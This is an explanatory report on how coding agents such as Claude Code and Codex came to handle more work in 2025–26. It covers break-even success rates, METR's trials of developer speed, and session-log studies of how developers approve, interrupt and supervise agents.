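| GPT-5 | 3.6 h | 74% | −1 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h | 79% | +2 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 88% | +8 min |

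With these time estimates, agents began to save time on one-hour tasks at about the time of the winter releases. The exact crossover point means little, because the 45-minute figure is invented and METR bases its one-hour task length on someone new to the project. But an ordinary improvement in reliability, from 74% to 79%, is enough to reverse the decision about whether to use an agent.

### Fewer failures and longer chains

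Once an agent is well past break-even, further gains save little time on each task but make failures much rarer. A developer who hands over ten tasks a day would see, on average, one failure every day at a 90% success rate, one every two working days at 95%, and one every ten working days at 99%.

GPT-5.1 succeeded on 95.6% of tasks in the telecoms part of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark that followed τ-bench. GPT-5.2 raised that to 98.7%. The gain was only 3.1 points, but it reduced failures from one in 23 tasks to one in 77.

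Long intervals between failures also affect trust. The chance of 20 successes in a row is 12% at a success rate of 90%, 36% at 95% and 82% at 99%. In an interview quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy describes asking agents for more and more in December until he could say, "I can't remember the last time I corrected it". He then trusted them more. This fits a falling failure rate, but someone who trusts an agent more may also check it less and so find fewer mistakes.

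Errors matter even more when tasks depend on each other. If failures are independent, an agent that succeeds at 70% of tasks completes five in a row only 17% of the time, while one that succeeds at 95% does so 77% of the time.

| Success rate per task | Average saving in the example | Average failures | All five tasks in a chain succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −3 min | 3 in 10 | 17% |
| 80% | +3 min | 1 in 5 | 33% |
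| 90% | +9 min | 1 in 10 | 59% |
| 95% | +12 min | 1 in 20 | 77% |
| 99% | +14 min | 1 in 100 | 95% |

A developer who leaves an agent alone for an afternoon will usually come back to a failed project with the first agent and a finished one with the 95% agent. This may be why so many accounts from that winter describe whole projects and hours of unattended work. But one more percentage point per task adds at most five points to the success rate of a chain of five tasks, so a small gain makes a large difference only in long chains. The true figures would also differ from these because real agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks and can sometimes repair their own mistakes.

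### Releases, prices, tools and habits

Progress felt sudden partly because users receive a model's improvements all at once when it is released, even if it improved a little every day in training. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, a release every ten weeks would raise it by nearly half each time. The step is larger for people who don't try every release. Someone who gave up on agents in the spring and tried again over the Christmas holidays would have experienced more than half a year of progress at once.

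Anthropic also cut the price of its Opus models, from 15 dollars per million input tokens and 75 per million output tokens for Opus 4 to 5 and 25 for Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds*. It removed the special caps on Opus for Claude Code users and raised overall limits for some subscribers. One customer in its announcement called earlier Opus models "cost prohibitive". For such users, part of the change in November was that they could now use Anthropic's best model all day. But lower prices can't explain the enthusiasm for GPT-5.2, which cost 40% more per token than GPT-5.1.

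The tools around the models improved at the same time. With Opus 4.5, Anthropic updated a mode of Claude Code that asks the user questions before it starts and writes a plan the user can edit. It also let people run several sessions side by side in its desktop app. Features like these can reduce the time a developer spends on requests and checks, which lowers the break-even rate without any change in the model. Better models can reduce it too. In early tests of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI found that the agent made more progress per turn and asked fewer clarifying questions. (The model wrote the program that counted these itself.)

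Users also learned to delegate better, since a developer who starts to delegate has a reason to write better instructions and tests. In the example, cutting the time for requests and checks from 45 minutes to 30 raises the saving at an 80% success rate from 3 minutes to 18. The model's improvement from 70% to 80% added only 6 minutes to the saving, but it may have led the developer to make the other changes. In hindsight, the developer could easily credit the model with the whole gain.

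### Pass/fail scores and smooth progress

Well before coding agents became popular, researchers argued about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. In 2022, two groups reported that some abilities seemed to appear abruptly as models grew larger. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that part of the abruptness might come from how researchers score the models' answers.

Fogelson and colleagues restate the argument using the arithmetic for a chain of tasks, but with tokens in place of tasks. If a single wrong token spoils an answer of 100 tokens, a model that gets 97% of tokens right scores 5%. At 99% it scores 37%, and at 99.9% it scores 90%. A test that gave credit for each token would show a small, steady improvement over the same range.

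The abrupt change in the score is still real. A developer who needs a program that runs gets little from one that is 97% correct, so the pass/fail score may be the more accurate measure of what the tool is worth to them. Developers who are happy to repair the last few lines would see the gradual improvement.

Pass/fail scoring also does not fully explain why progress felt sudden in the winter of 2025–26. SWE-bench Verified scores each task as pass or fail, yet results on it rose by only about four points. Developers may have judged agents by a stricter test, such as whether an agent could finish a whole project without help, and results on that test could have changed much more.

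Some abilities did improve sharply on a graded scale. OpenAI tested whether models could find and reproduce one of eight similar passages in a very long text, and it scored each answer by how closely it matched the correct passage. On texts of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.1 scored 29.6% and GPT-5.2 scored 77.0%. Pass/fail scoring can't have produced this jump. The skill would help a coding agent use the old commands and results that fill its prompt over hours of work. It may be part of the "coherence" that Karpathy noticed, although no experiment has tested the connection.

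### Waves and tides

The most extensive evidence for gradual progress comes from outside software. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways AI could take over work. In a crashing wave, models quickly go from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, they improve steadily at tasks of every length.

Researchers at MIT took more than 6,600 task descriptions from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. They chose only tasks that involved a substantial amount of text and for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They wrote about 12,000 concrete examples of these tasks and had several models from a set of 41 answer each one. People with experience of the work then gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. A score of 7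 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

The models reached that standard 60% of the time, and a score of 9, better than an average worker, 27% of the time. Their success rate fell only slowly as tasks got longer. In the fitted curve, making a task ten times as long reduced the log-odds of success by 0.27, which lowered the success rate by about 6.6 percentage points. Mertens and colleagues applied the same method to METR's data and found a reduction in log-odds of 1.08. The two horizons that METR published for GPT-5 imply a reduction of about 1.9 for that model alone.

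The best models also improved steadily. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, their success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models gained about as much on long tasks as on short ones. If this pace continued, success rates on most of the tasks would reach 88 to 97% by 2030.

These results also show why a doubling time can mislead. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task AI can complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's 129 days (about 4.2 months). But success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, so a small rise in success greatly increases the task length at a given success rate. At this pace, the success rate on a given task would still take about six years to rise from 25% to 75%. They therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate itself.

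METR's steeper curve also implies more gradual progress when one follows a single task. With GPT-5's steepness, raising the success rate on a task from 25% to 75% requires a time horizon about 15 times as long. If the horizon doubles every 129 days, that takes more than 16 months, which is much faster than six years but still not sudden. Even on METR's figures, the average improvement on any given task was too slow to explain by itself why so many people changed their minds in December.

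Mertens and colleagues couldn't have observed a jump that winter, because their data end in the third quarter of 2025. They also tested models rather than agents, giving each model all the information in one prompt and asking for at most 700 words, with no files to open or programs to run. The computing and mathematics tasks would take a person 20 hours on average, which is a lot of work to represent in 700 words. This setup leaves out much of what makes long software tasks hard, such as finding the relevant code and recovering from an earlier mistake, which may be one reason their curve is so flat.

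Mertens and colleagues examined other explanations for the difference from METR. Removing the shortest tasks from METR's data hardly changed its slope. Errors in workers' estimates of task length could account for the whole gap only if the estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about 5.5, which they consider implausible. The subject alone doesn't explain it either, since their slope for computing and mathematics was 0.29, close to the average. They suspect that the kind of task matters most, because METR's tasks usually have one correct result, while theirs often have many acceptable ones.

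### How a gradual average can feel abrupt

Progress can feel sudden to individual developers even when the average changes smoothly, if their break-even rates differ. Suppose the break-even rates of a large group of developers are spread evenly between 40% and 100%, depending on their tests, their projects and how quickly they read code. When the agents' success rate rises from 70% to 80%, the share of developers who save time by delegating rises from one half to two thirds. A survey of the group would show moderate growth, but the one in six developers whose break-even rate was passed would have switched from doing all such tasks by hand to delegating them all. Having seen the largest change, they would also have the most to write about.

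The same thing can happen within one person's work. A developer whose tasks all resemble each other might hand over nearly all of them in a week, while one with varied work would hand over the easily checked tasks first. The second case would fit the developer who went from 20% to 60% help over several months and two rounds of releases.

Broad measures of ability support the part of this account that says progress was smooth. Wiblin prefers the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks from many fields. The index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times as fast after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. On this measure, progress sped up more than a year before the change of mood and continued at the new pace through December 2025.

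Different thresholds don't explain why so many people seem to have crossed theirs in the same few weeks. Many developers may have had similar thresholds, perhaps because they did similar work with the same tools. Or some who could already have gained from agents in October may have tried them only in December, because they had free time and cheaper access and saw enthusiastic posts from people they trusted. Wiblin notes that opinion about AI has swung up and down since 2021 without following the technology very closely.

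### Telling the explanations apart

The most direct way to test whether the models themselves improved abruptly would be to run the autumn and winter models on the same tasks in both the old and new scaffolds. If Opus 4.5 did much better than Sonnet 4.5 in October's version of Claude Code, the improvement came from the model, but if Sonnet 4.5 did nearly as well as Opus 4.5 in the newer version, it came from the tools. Scoring partial progress as well as final success would show whether a pass/fail threshold had exaggerated the change. The companies could also test versions saved during training to see whether ability rose steadily between releases.

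The break-even account instead predicts that developers with quick, reliable checks started to delegate before those with slow ones, and that each switched when the success rate on their own kind of task passed c/H. Testing this requires records of individual developers, including how long they spent on requests, checks and repairs. A sudden increase in delegation without a sudden increase in success on comparable tasks would support the account.

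If price mattered most, use should have grown mainly among people held back by the old Opus prices and caps, and much less among users of the more expensive GPT-5.2. If learning mattered most, experienced users should have kept improving for months with the same model, while newcomers gained less from it at first. A company could rule out the influence of reputation by randomly assigning developers an old or new model without telling them which they had. It would also have to time their work, because developers can feel much faster with an agent even when their speed hasn't changed.

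## METR's experiments on whether AI makes developers faster

Early in 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had saved them time. The tools are now well out of date, but the trial is still the clearest evidence that developers can misjudge their own speed. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer agents, so many developers were reluctant to work without AI that the comparison became unreliable.

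### Sixteen developers and a coin flip

Earlier trials had often used artificial tasks. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, for example, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) timed 96 Google engineers on one complex task and estimated that AI features reduced the time it took by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied how AI affects ordinary work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer supplied a list of real bugs and features to work on. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on their projects for about five years.

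Before starting a task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI. If so, they could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers defined each task before the coin flip, they couldn't appear more productive with AI just by cutting their work into smaller pieces. They finished 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

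The developers' forecasts imply that AI would cut a task that takes 100 minutes without it to 76 minutes. After the trial, they thought AI had cut the time to 80 minutes, but the measured time was 119. The outside economists and machine-learning researchers METR asked were even further off, expecting 61 or 62 minutes.

### From hours to a percentage

If one simply compares average times, the tasks with AI took 34% longer. But the coin flips happened to give AI somewhat harder tasks, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

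ln T = α + β × AI + δ ln F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast for doing it without AI, AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. The coefficient β is the average difference in the logarithm of time between tasks with and without AI allowed, for the same forecast. The formula e^β − 1 turns it into a percentage, so a β of 0.174 means tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Taking logarithms makes the regression estimate a proportional change, which keeps a few very long tasks from dominating the result. Including the forecasts removes a good deal of noise, and AI can't have affected them because the developers made them before the coin flip.

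The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, which only just excludes no effect, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. Other versions of the regression also showed a slowdown. On tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by the length of the recordings and 24% when measured by the developers' own reports of their time. The researchers checked 54 recordings of work without AI and found only three cases of cheating.

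### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues watched screen recordings and labelled what the developers were doing at intervals of about ten seconds. In the 74 recordings that passed their quality checks, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing what it produced. They were idle slightly more often. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of their time and waiting took about 4%, which together come to roughly 15 minutes of a 119-minute task, not counting prompting.

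The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated, and more than half of them said they often had to make major changes to its code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the code away and wrote it by hand. Because the tools were so unreliable and the developers could work quickly without them, AI's success rate was probably below the break-even rate on many of the tasks. The developers could have stopped using AI, but didn't because they thought it was helping.

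The researchers found some evidence for five of 21 possible causes of the slowdown: the developers' optimism about AI, AI's unreliability, the size of the projects, the developers' familiarity with them, and unwritten knowledge about the code. Developers lost more time on the kinds of tasks they already knew well. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how AI affects newcomers or work on small new projects, where the researchers thought AI might well save a lot of time.

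Practice may also have mattered, but we can't tell from the trial whether it did. The one developer who had reported more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. After the paper came out, a second developer admitted misreporting their experience and said it had been over 100 hours. That developer was slower with AI, and AI's estimated effect on the two developers' speed, taken together, was about zero.

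### The second trial

In August 2025 METR began again with newer tools, at a time when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 new ones joined. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR (2026) published the results on 24 February:

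| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means the task took less time with AI. Both new intervals include zero, so the raw results don't establish that AI saved either group any time, although the returning developers' estimate moved 37 percentage points toward a speedup.

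METR thought developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, mainly because of what participants told it, but it called the data only very weak evidence of how much more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the new data suggest recent models cause "material acceleration". The more cautious wording fits the intervals better.

### Tasks that never entered the trial

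Each task that a developer submitted had a 50% chance of being one they had to do without AI. By late 2025, many developers didn't want to risk that. Between 30% and 50% told METR that they were holding back some tasks, and others declined to take part. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. If developers withhold the tasks on which AI saves the most time, the trial underestimates how useful AI is. The absence of the keenest AI users has the same effect.

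Some developers also failed to finish tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the tasks that proved slowest by hand, the remaining tasks make manual work look faster than it is, which again hides some of AI's advantage. Adjusting for forecasts can correct this only for tasks that looked long in advance.

METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the speed-up. That follows only if developers can tell which tasks AI helps with, and those in the first trial misjudged its effect by about 40 percentage points. If developers' expectations were at least roughly right by late 2025, including the withheld tasks would have raised the estimate, but by an unknown amount, because nobody timed them.

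Developers' reluctance to work without AI is also evidence about how they work. When METR recruited for the first trial, nobody it spoke to mentioned losing access to AI as a reason not to take part. A year later, it was the main obstacle to recruitment. One developer from the first trial was torn about coming back because "I really like using AI!", and another compared coding by hand to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Lower pay may explain some of the change, since METR had cut the rate to 50 dollars an hour. But developers were turning down paid work on tasks they chose themselves because they would have to do half of it without AI.

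Many experienced developers had built their routines around agents, but that is only weak evidence that agents made them faster. After METR's first trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, although AI had slowed the group down. Some found that working with it took less effort, which is a good reason to keep using a tool even if it doesn't save time.

### Several agents at once

A second problem was that developers using agents no longer knew how much time to record for a task. Many would start an agent on one task and do something unrelated while it ran. Suppose three tasks each take an hour by hand. With an agent, each still takes an hour from start to finish but needs only 20 minutes of the developer's attention. A developer who runs all three together finishes them in one hour instead of three. If that developer records an hour for each task, the trial shows no speed-up, even though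 output has tripled.

Recording only the 20 minutes would give the right answer in this example, but in practice it could overstate the agent's benefit, because the effort of switching between jobs is easy to leave out. A trial that compares single tasks also misses some of the benefit of agents, because developers can do other work while an agent runs.

METR judged two other problems to be smaller. Some developers' work differed in quality when they used AI, for instance in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. Extra tests would make AI look slower than it is, and careless code would make it look faster. Some developers also chose different tasks because they had agents, which biases the estimate upward as a measure of how much AI helps with the work they would otherwise have done.

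### Time saved, output and value

Even a perfect measurement of time per task would not show how much more a developer achieves in a week. Suppose a developer used to spend 20 hours a week on ten code changes, two hours each. An agent can now handle five of them with half an hour of the developer's attention each, but it is useless for the other five, so the ten changes take 12.5 hours. The developer uses the remaining 7.5 hours for 15 extra half-hour jobs, such as dashboards and small tools, that would each have taken two hours by hand. These are nice to have, but each is worth only a tenth as much as an ordinary change.

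| Measure | Before | With the agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on a change that suits the agent | 2 h | 0.5 h | 4 times as fast |
| Time on the original ten changes | 20 h | 12.5 h | 1.6 times as fast |
| Changes per week | 10 | 25 | 2.5 times as many |
| Value per week (ordinary change = 1) | 10 | 11.5 | 1.15 times as much |

All four gains are for the same developer in the same week. If the developer submitted only the five changes that don't suit the agent, a trial would show no gain.

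In a May note on task substitution, METR (2026) separates the speed-up on old tasks (those a person would do without AI) from the speed-up on new tasks (those the person chooses once AI is available). In the note's example, the speed-ups are 1.6x and 2.5x. METR shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between the two. The speed-up on old tasks understates the gain because it ignores the benefit of moving to work that AI has made quicker, while the speed-up on new tasks overstates it because it includes work the person would not have done without AI.

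The developer in the example gains less than either figure because the important coding work has run out. METR's ordering assumes that people spend their time as well as they can, and in effect that there is always more worthwhile work to do. If the developer had found 7.5 more hours of work like the original ten changes, value would have risen by 60%. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a job that someone does only because AI has made it quicker.

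Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI doesn't help with the other half, then in a standard economic model the value of the researcher's work is proportional to the square root of the amount of code multiplied by the square root of everything else. Eight times the code therefore makes the work √8, or about 2.8, times as valuable.

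Kwa estimates the gain in value at about 2.5 times, allowing for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code. Wordier code would reduce the gain further. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote an estimated 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines per finished change. If the true factor is in the middle of that range, Anthropic's eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4 times and the gain in value to about 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's model, which generously assumes that researchers spend their time wisely.

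### Estimates from transcripts

METR also looked for methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. In an exploratory study from February, METR (2026) used 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff ran in January. A language model read a condensed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts without AI. METR divided this estimate by the time the staff member had spent, which it measured by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, however many agents were running.

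The resulting factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. METR treats them as a soft upper limit on how much more productive its staff had become. It checked the model's time estimates against 34 human ones, and the model's were usually too long. One reason is that the staff know their own work and do it faster than a typical engineer would. Counting windows may also exaggerate the savings, since half an hour spent reading code without typing adds nothing to the time counted.

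The sample also contained many "Cadillac tasks", which people would not have done without AI. Looking back at eight pull requests, one staff member judged that three and a half of them were of this kind. Those accounted for about 47% of the hours of manual work that AI had supposedly saved.

People also don't spend the whole day with Claude Code. METR gives the example of a researcher who codes with it for four hours at four times the usual speed and spends another four hours in meetings. Without AI, the day's work would have taken 20 hours, so the gain is 2.5 times. But that figure is based on the coding tasks the researcher chose with AI available. If the researcher's day before AI was also half coding and half meetings, that earlier day's work would now take five hours instead of eight, a gain of only 1.6 times.

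This method does at least capture parallel work. The person with the highest factor had at least 2.3 main agents running on average, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Seven people are too few to show that running more agents causes higher productivity. Someone running several agents may give them less valuable tasks just to keep them busy.

### Asking people

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI changed their speed and, separately, the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. This gap is consistent with people using AI partly for work they would otherwise have skipped.

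The absolute figures are less reliable. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may well have been more willing to fill in a long survey about AI. METR looked into the seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they remembered that developers in the first trial had wrongly believed AI sped them up.

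### One task for everybody

Another way round the refusals is to let everyone use AI but vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) reports a pilot that randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active work to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model (gives a trained model further training). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

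This design addresses several of the earlier problems. Nobody could withhold the task, and nobody had to work by hand. The clock measured human work, so it mattered less how long an agent ran by itself. However, the pilot does not estimate how much faster people are with AI than without it. It also covers only one optimisation task with a score that agents can check themselves, which is the kind of work that suits them best. A newer model might help much less with a bug in a million lines of unfamiliar code, so the 1.8 can't simply be applied to a whole company, even though METR separately estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

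The time a task takes also doesn't measure what the developer learned from it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 54 computer science students one of two assistants for building a small web game, a variant of noughts and crosses. One was an agent that edited the student's files, and the other was a chatbot that couldn't see the code and supplied only general snippets of up to five lines, so students using it had to write most of the code themselves. Both used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

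The students with the agent finished sooner, and their games met more of the requirements. They then answered 12 questions about their own code while able to see only a few snippets of it, and scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower than the other students, a large difference by the usual conventions. In a final task, everyone had to add features to their game using only the chatbot. The agent group's early lead mostly disappeared, even though they started from better code.

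When Balepur and colleagues compared students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse at extending them. This comparison is less reliable than the others because the quality of the first version wasn't randomly assigned. A student who got a good result with only the chatbot was probably a stronger programmer to begin with.

The students also had a much weaker agent than those available in late 2026, and a 20-minute extension is a small test of maintenance. Still, METR's timings would not capture the loss of understanding unless it slowed developers before they finished the task. The loss was greatest among students who pasted the instructions straight into the prompt or accepted the agent's edits automatically. These students may have been less interested from the start, so the study doesn't show whether supervising the agent more closely would have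 helped them. Most students still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy to use.

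## Claude Code records: how much work people hand over and how they supervise it

Many developers would not work without their agents, which caused problems for METR's second trial. Companies that sell agents can study developers without taking their agents away, because they already hold records of ordinary sessions. These records show how long people leave an agent alone, how often they approve its actions one at a time, and how often they stop it, but not how long the work would have taken by hand.

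### One turn in a thousand

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions, including interactive use of Claude Code. It measures Claude Code's independence by the length of a turn, which starts when the agent begins work on a message and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months.

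The longest turns changed much more. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The typical session had about four turns in Anthropic's June 2026 follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, so a turn that long comes up roughly once in 250 sessions.

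Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) described a similar range. On production software, they usually handed over small, well-defined tasks that took the agent a minute at most. One developer let the agent run for 20 to 25 minutes, but on prototypes.

Anthropic compares its figures with METR's five-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 and suggests that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. Its warning that the two aren't directly comparable is a stronger point, because turn length measures how long the agent runs, while the horizon measures how long tasks take people. A developer who needs a 75% success rate to break even also has good reason to give the model tasks much shorter than METR's horizon, which is set at a 50% success rate.

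### From approving to watching

During the study, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default, but they could turn on automatic approval for all actions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

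People who trust an agent more also interrupt it more, because they supervise it differently. Someone who approves every step can block a mistake by refusing permission and seldom needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt it to stop a mistake. If an agent goes wrong in one turn in ten and two developers always notice, the one who approves each step will never interrupt and the one who lets it run will interrupt 10% of turns, although they supervise equally well.

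Users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. At that rate, if refusals are independent, users refuse at least one request in 14% of turns that contain five.

The switch from approving to watching could explain the whole rise in interruptions, from 5% to 9% of turns, but only if people interrupt far more often when they watch. If each way of working has a fixed interruption rate, and experience changes only how often people choose each one, users would have to interrupt about 1% of turns when they approve each step and 21% when they don't. A gap that wide seems unlikely, so experienced users probably also attempt harder tasks or have a better sense of when to step in. Comparing the two rates for the same users would test this.

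The curves may also exaggerate how much individuals change. They cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out averaged about five a day. Users this active may have trusted the agent from the start.

Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring the agent. Some are, but users don't always interrupt because they caught a mistake. When Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32% were to supply missing context or corrections, 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

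Approving each step isn't proof of close supervision either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code later doesn't make up for this, because an agent that reads a file of passwords may leave no trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the habit "approval fatigue". If users were already approving many actions without looking closely, they gave up less oversight than the figures suggest when they stopped approving each step.

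### Anthropic's engineers in 2025

An earlier study shows the same shift among Anthropic's own staff, before the winter releases. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also compared 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August. Between those months, the longest series of consecutive actions in a transcript grew from 9.8 to 21.2 on average, while the number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Task difficulty rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale.

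The staff used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of it. They preferred to hand over work that was easy to check, self-contained, dull or low-stakes, and they kept most design decisions. One employee rarely used Claude for tasks of less than ten minutes. This is consistent with the break-even formula, because writing a request and checking the result takes a long time relative to such a short task.

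These answers are less reliable than the transcripts. The survey wasn't anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to reply. Staff reported that Claude's share of their work had doubled in a year, from 28%, but in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* they had to recall the earlier share and could give it only in bands 20 percentage points wide.

Respondents to a later survey of about 9,700 Claude users were more optimistic. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports that 33% thought AI could do 30 to 60% of their tasks, 14% thought 60 to 90%, and 4% thought all of them. So about half of users put the share at 30% or more, which is a weaker claim than the headline. Users were also estimating what AI could handle, and they may still want to check work they think it can do.

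### Larger requests and more agents

For its June study, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It used Claude to list the important decisions in each session and classify them by who made them. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each message led to about ten actions on average, or about 16 when the agent did most of the planning.

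People who knew the subject well got more work out of each message. Experts' messages led to 12 actions and novices' to five, a difference of 140%. But after Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the work, the month, the occupation and the model, each step on its five-level scale of expertise added only 9%, or about 41% from the lowest level to the highest. Much of the original gap therefore seems to come from the work experts bring.

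Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that requests to OpenAI's Codex grew larger. A model estimated how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who sent at least one request of eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The share who sent at least one request of an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

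A user who sends more requests is more likely to send at least one large one, even if the typical request hasn't changed. If every user drew requests at random from the same fixed mix, the rise in eight-hour requests would require about 14 times as many requests per user, while the rise in one-hour requests would require only 2.8 times as many. An increase in requests per user alone can't explain both, so the mix probably shifted toward larger tasks. New users may account for some of that shift, because the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June.

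*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) summarises a smaller study by Tang and colleagues that includes Cursor and GitHub's Copilot. In 11,579 sessions from 1,300 code repositories, developers rarely specified the whole task at the start. They refined the request as they went and managed the agent throughout.

### Two checks on Anthropic's figures

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their records. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code records from the client companies of an analytics firm. Both find mostly short turns and a few very long ones:

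| Source | Period | Median turn | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2025 to January 2026 | about 45 s | under 25 min, rising to over 45 min |
| Baumann and colleagues | January to September 2026 | about 20 s | 55 min |
| Jellyfish Research | spring 2026 | 1 min | 94 min |

The differences between rows don't show a trend, because the users and definitions differ. Jellyfish Research measures turns in whole minutes, with a minimum of one, and includes time when the agent was idle.

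The open-source developers interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. They far more often let it finish and then objected, and about 46% of their messages corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. Counting only interruptions therefore misses most of the corrections people make. A model labeled the messages, and its labels matched people's on whether a message was an objection in 79 of 100 test cases.

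The two studies differ on how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, while Baumann and colleagues found questions in only about 3% of turns. Baumann's team seems to have counted only uses of a special question tool, which would miss questions the agent wrote as ordinary text.

Between February and the late summer of 2026, the share of sessions in which agents wrote virtually all the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50%, but these developers still interrupted the agents and objected at about the same rate.

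### Did better models lengthen the turns?

Turn length was already rising when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, and it kept rising afterward without a jump at the release. The longest turns began to shorten somewhat in mid-January, about three weeks before the release of the stronger Opus 4.6. Anthropic argues that if better models were the only cause, turn length would have jumped with each release. It suggests that users' trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed.

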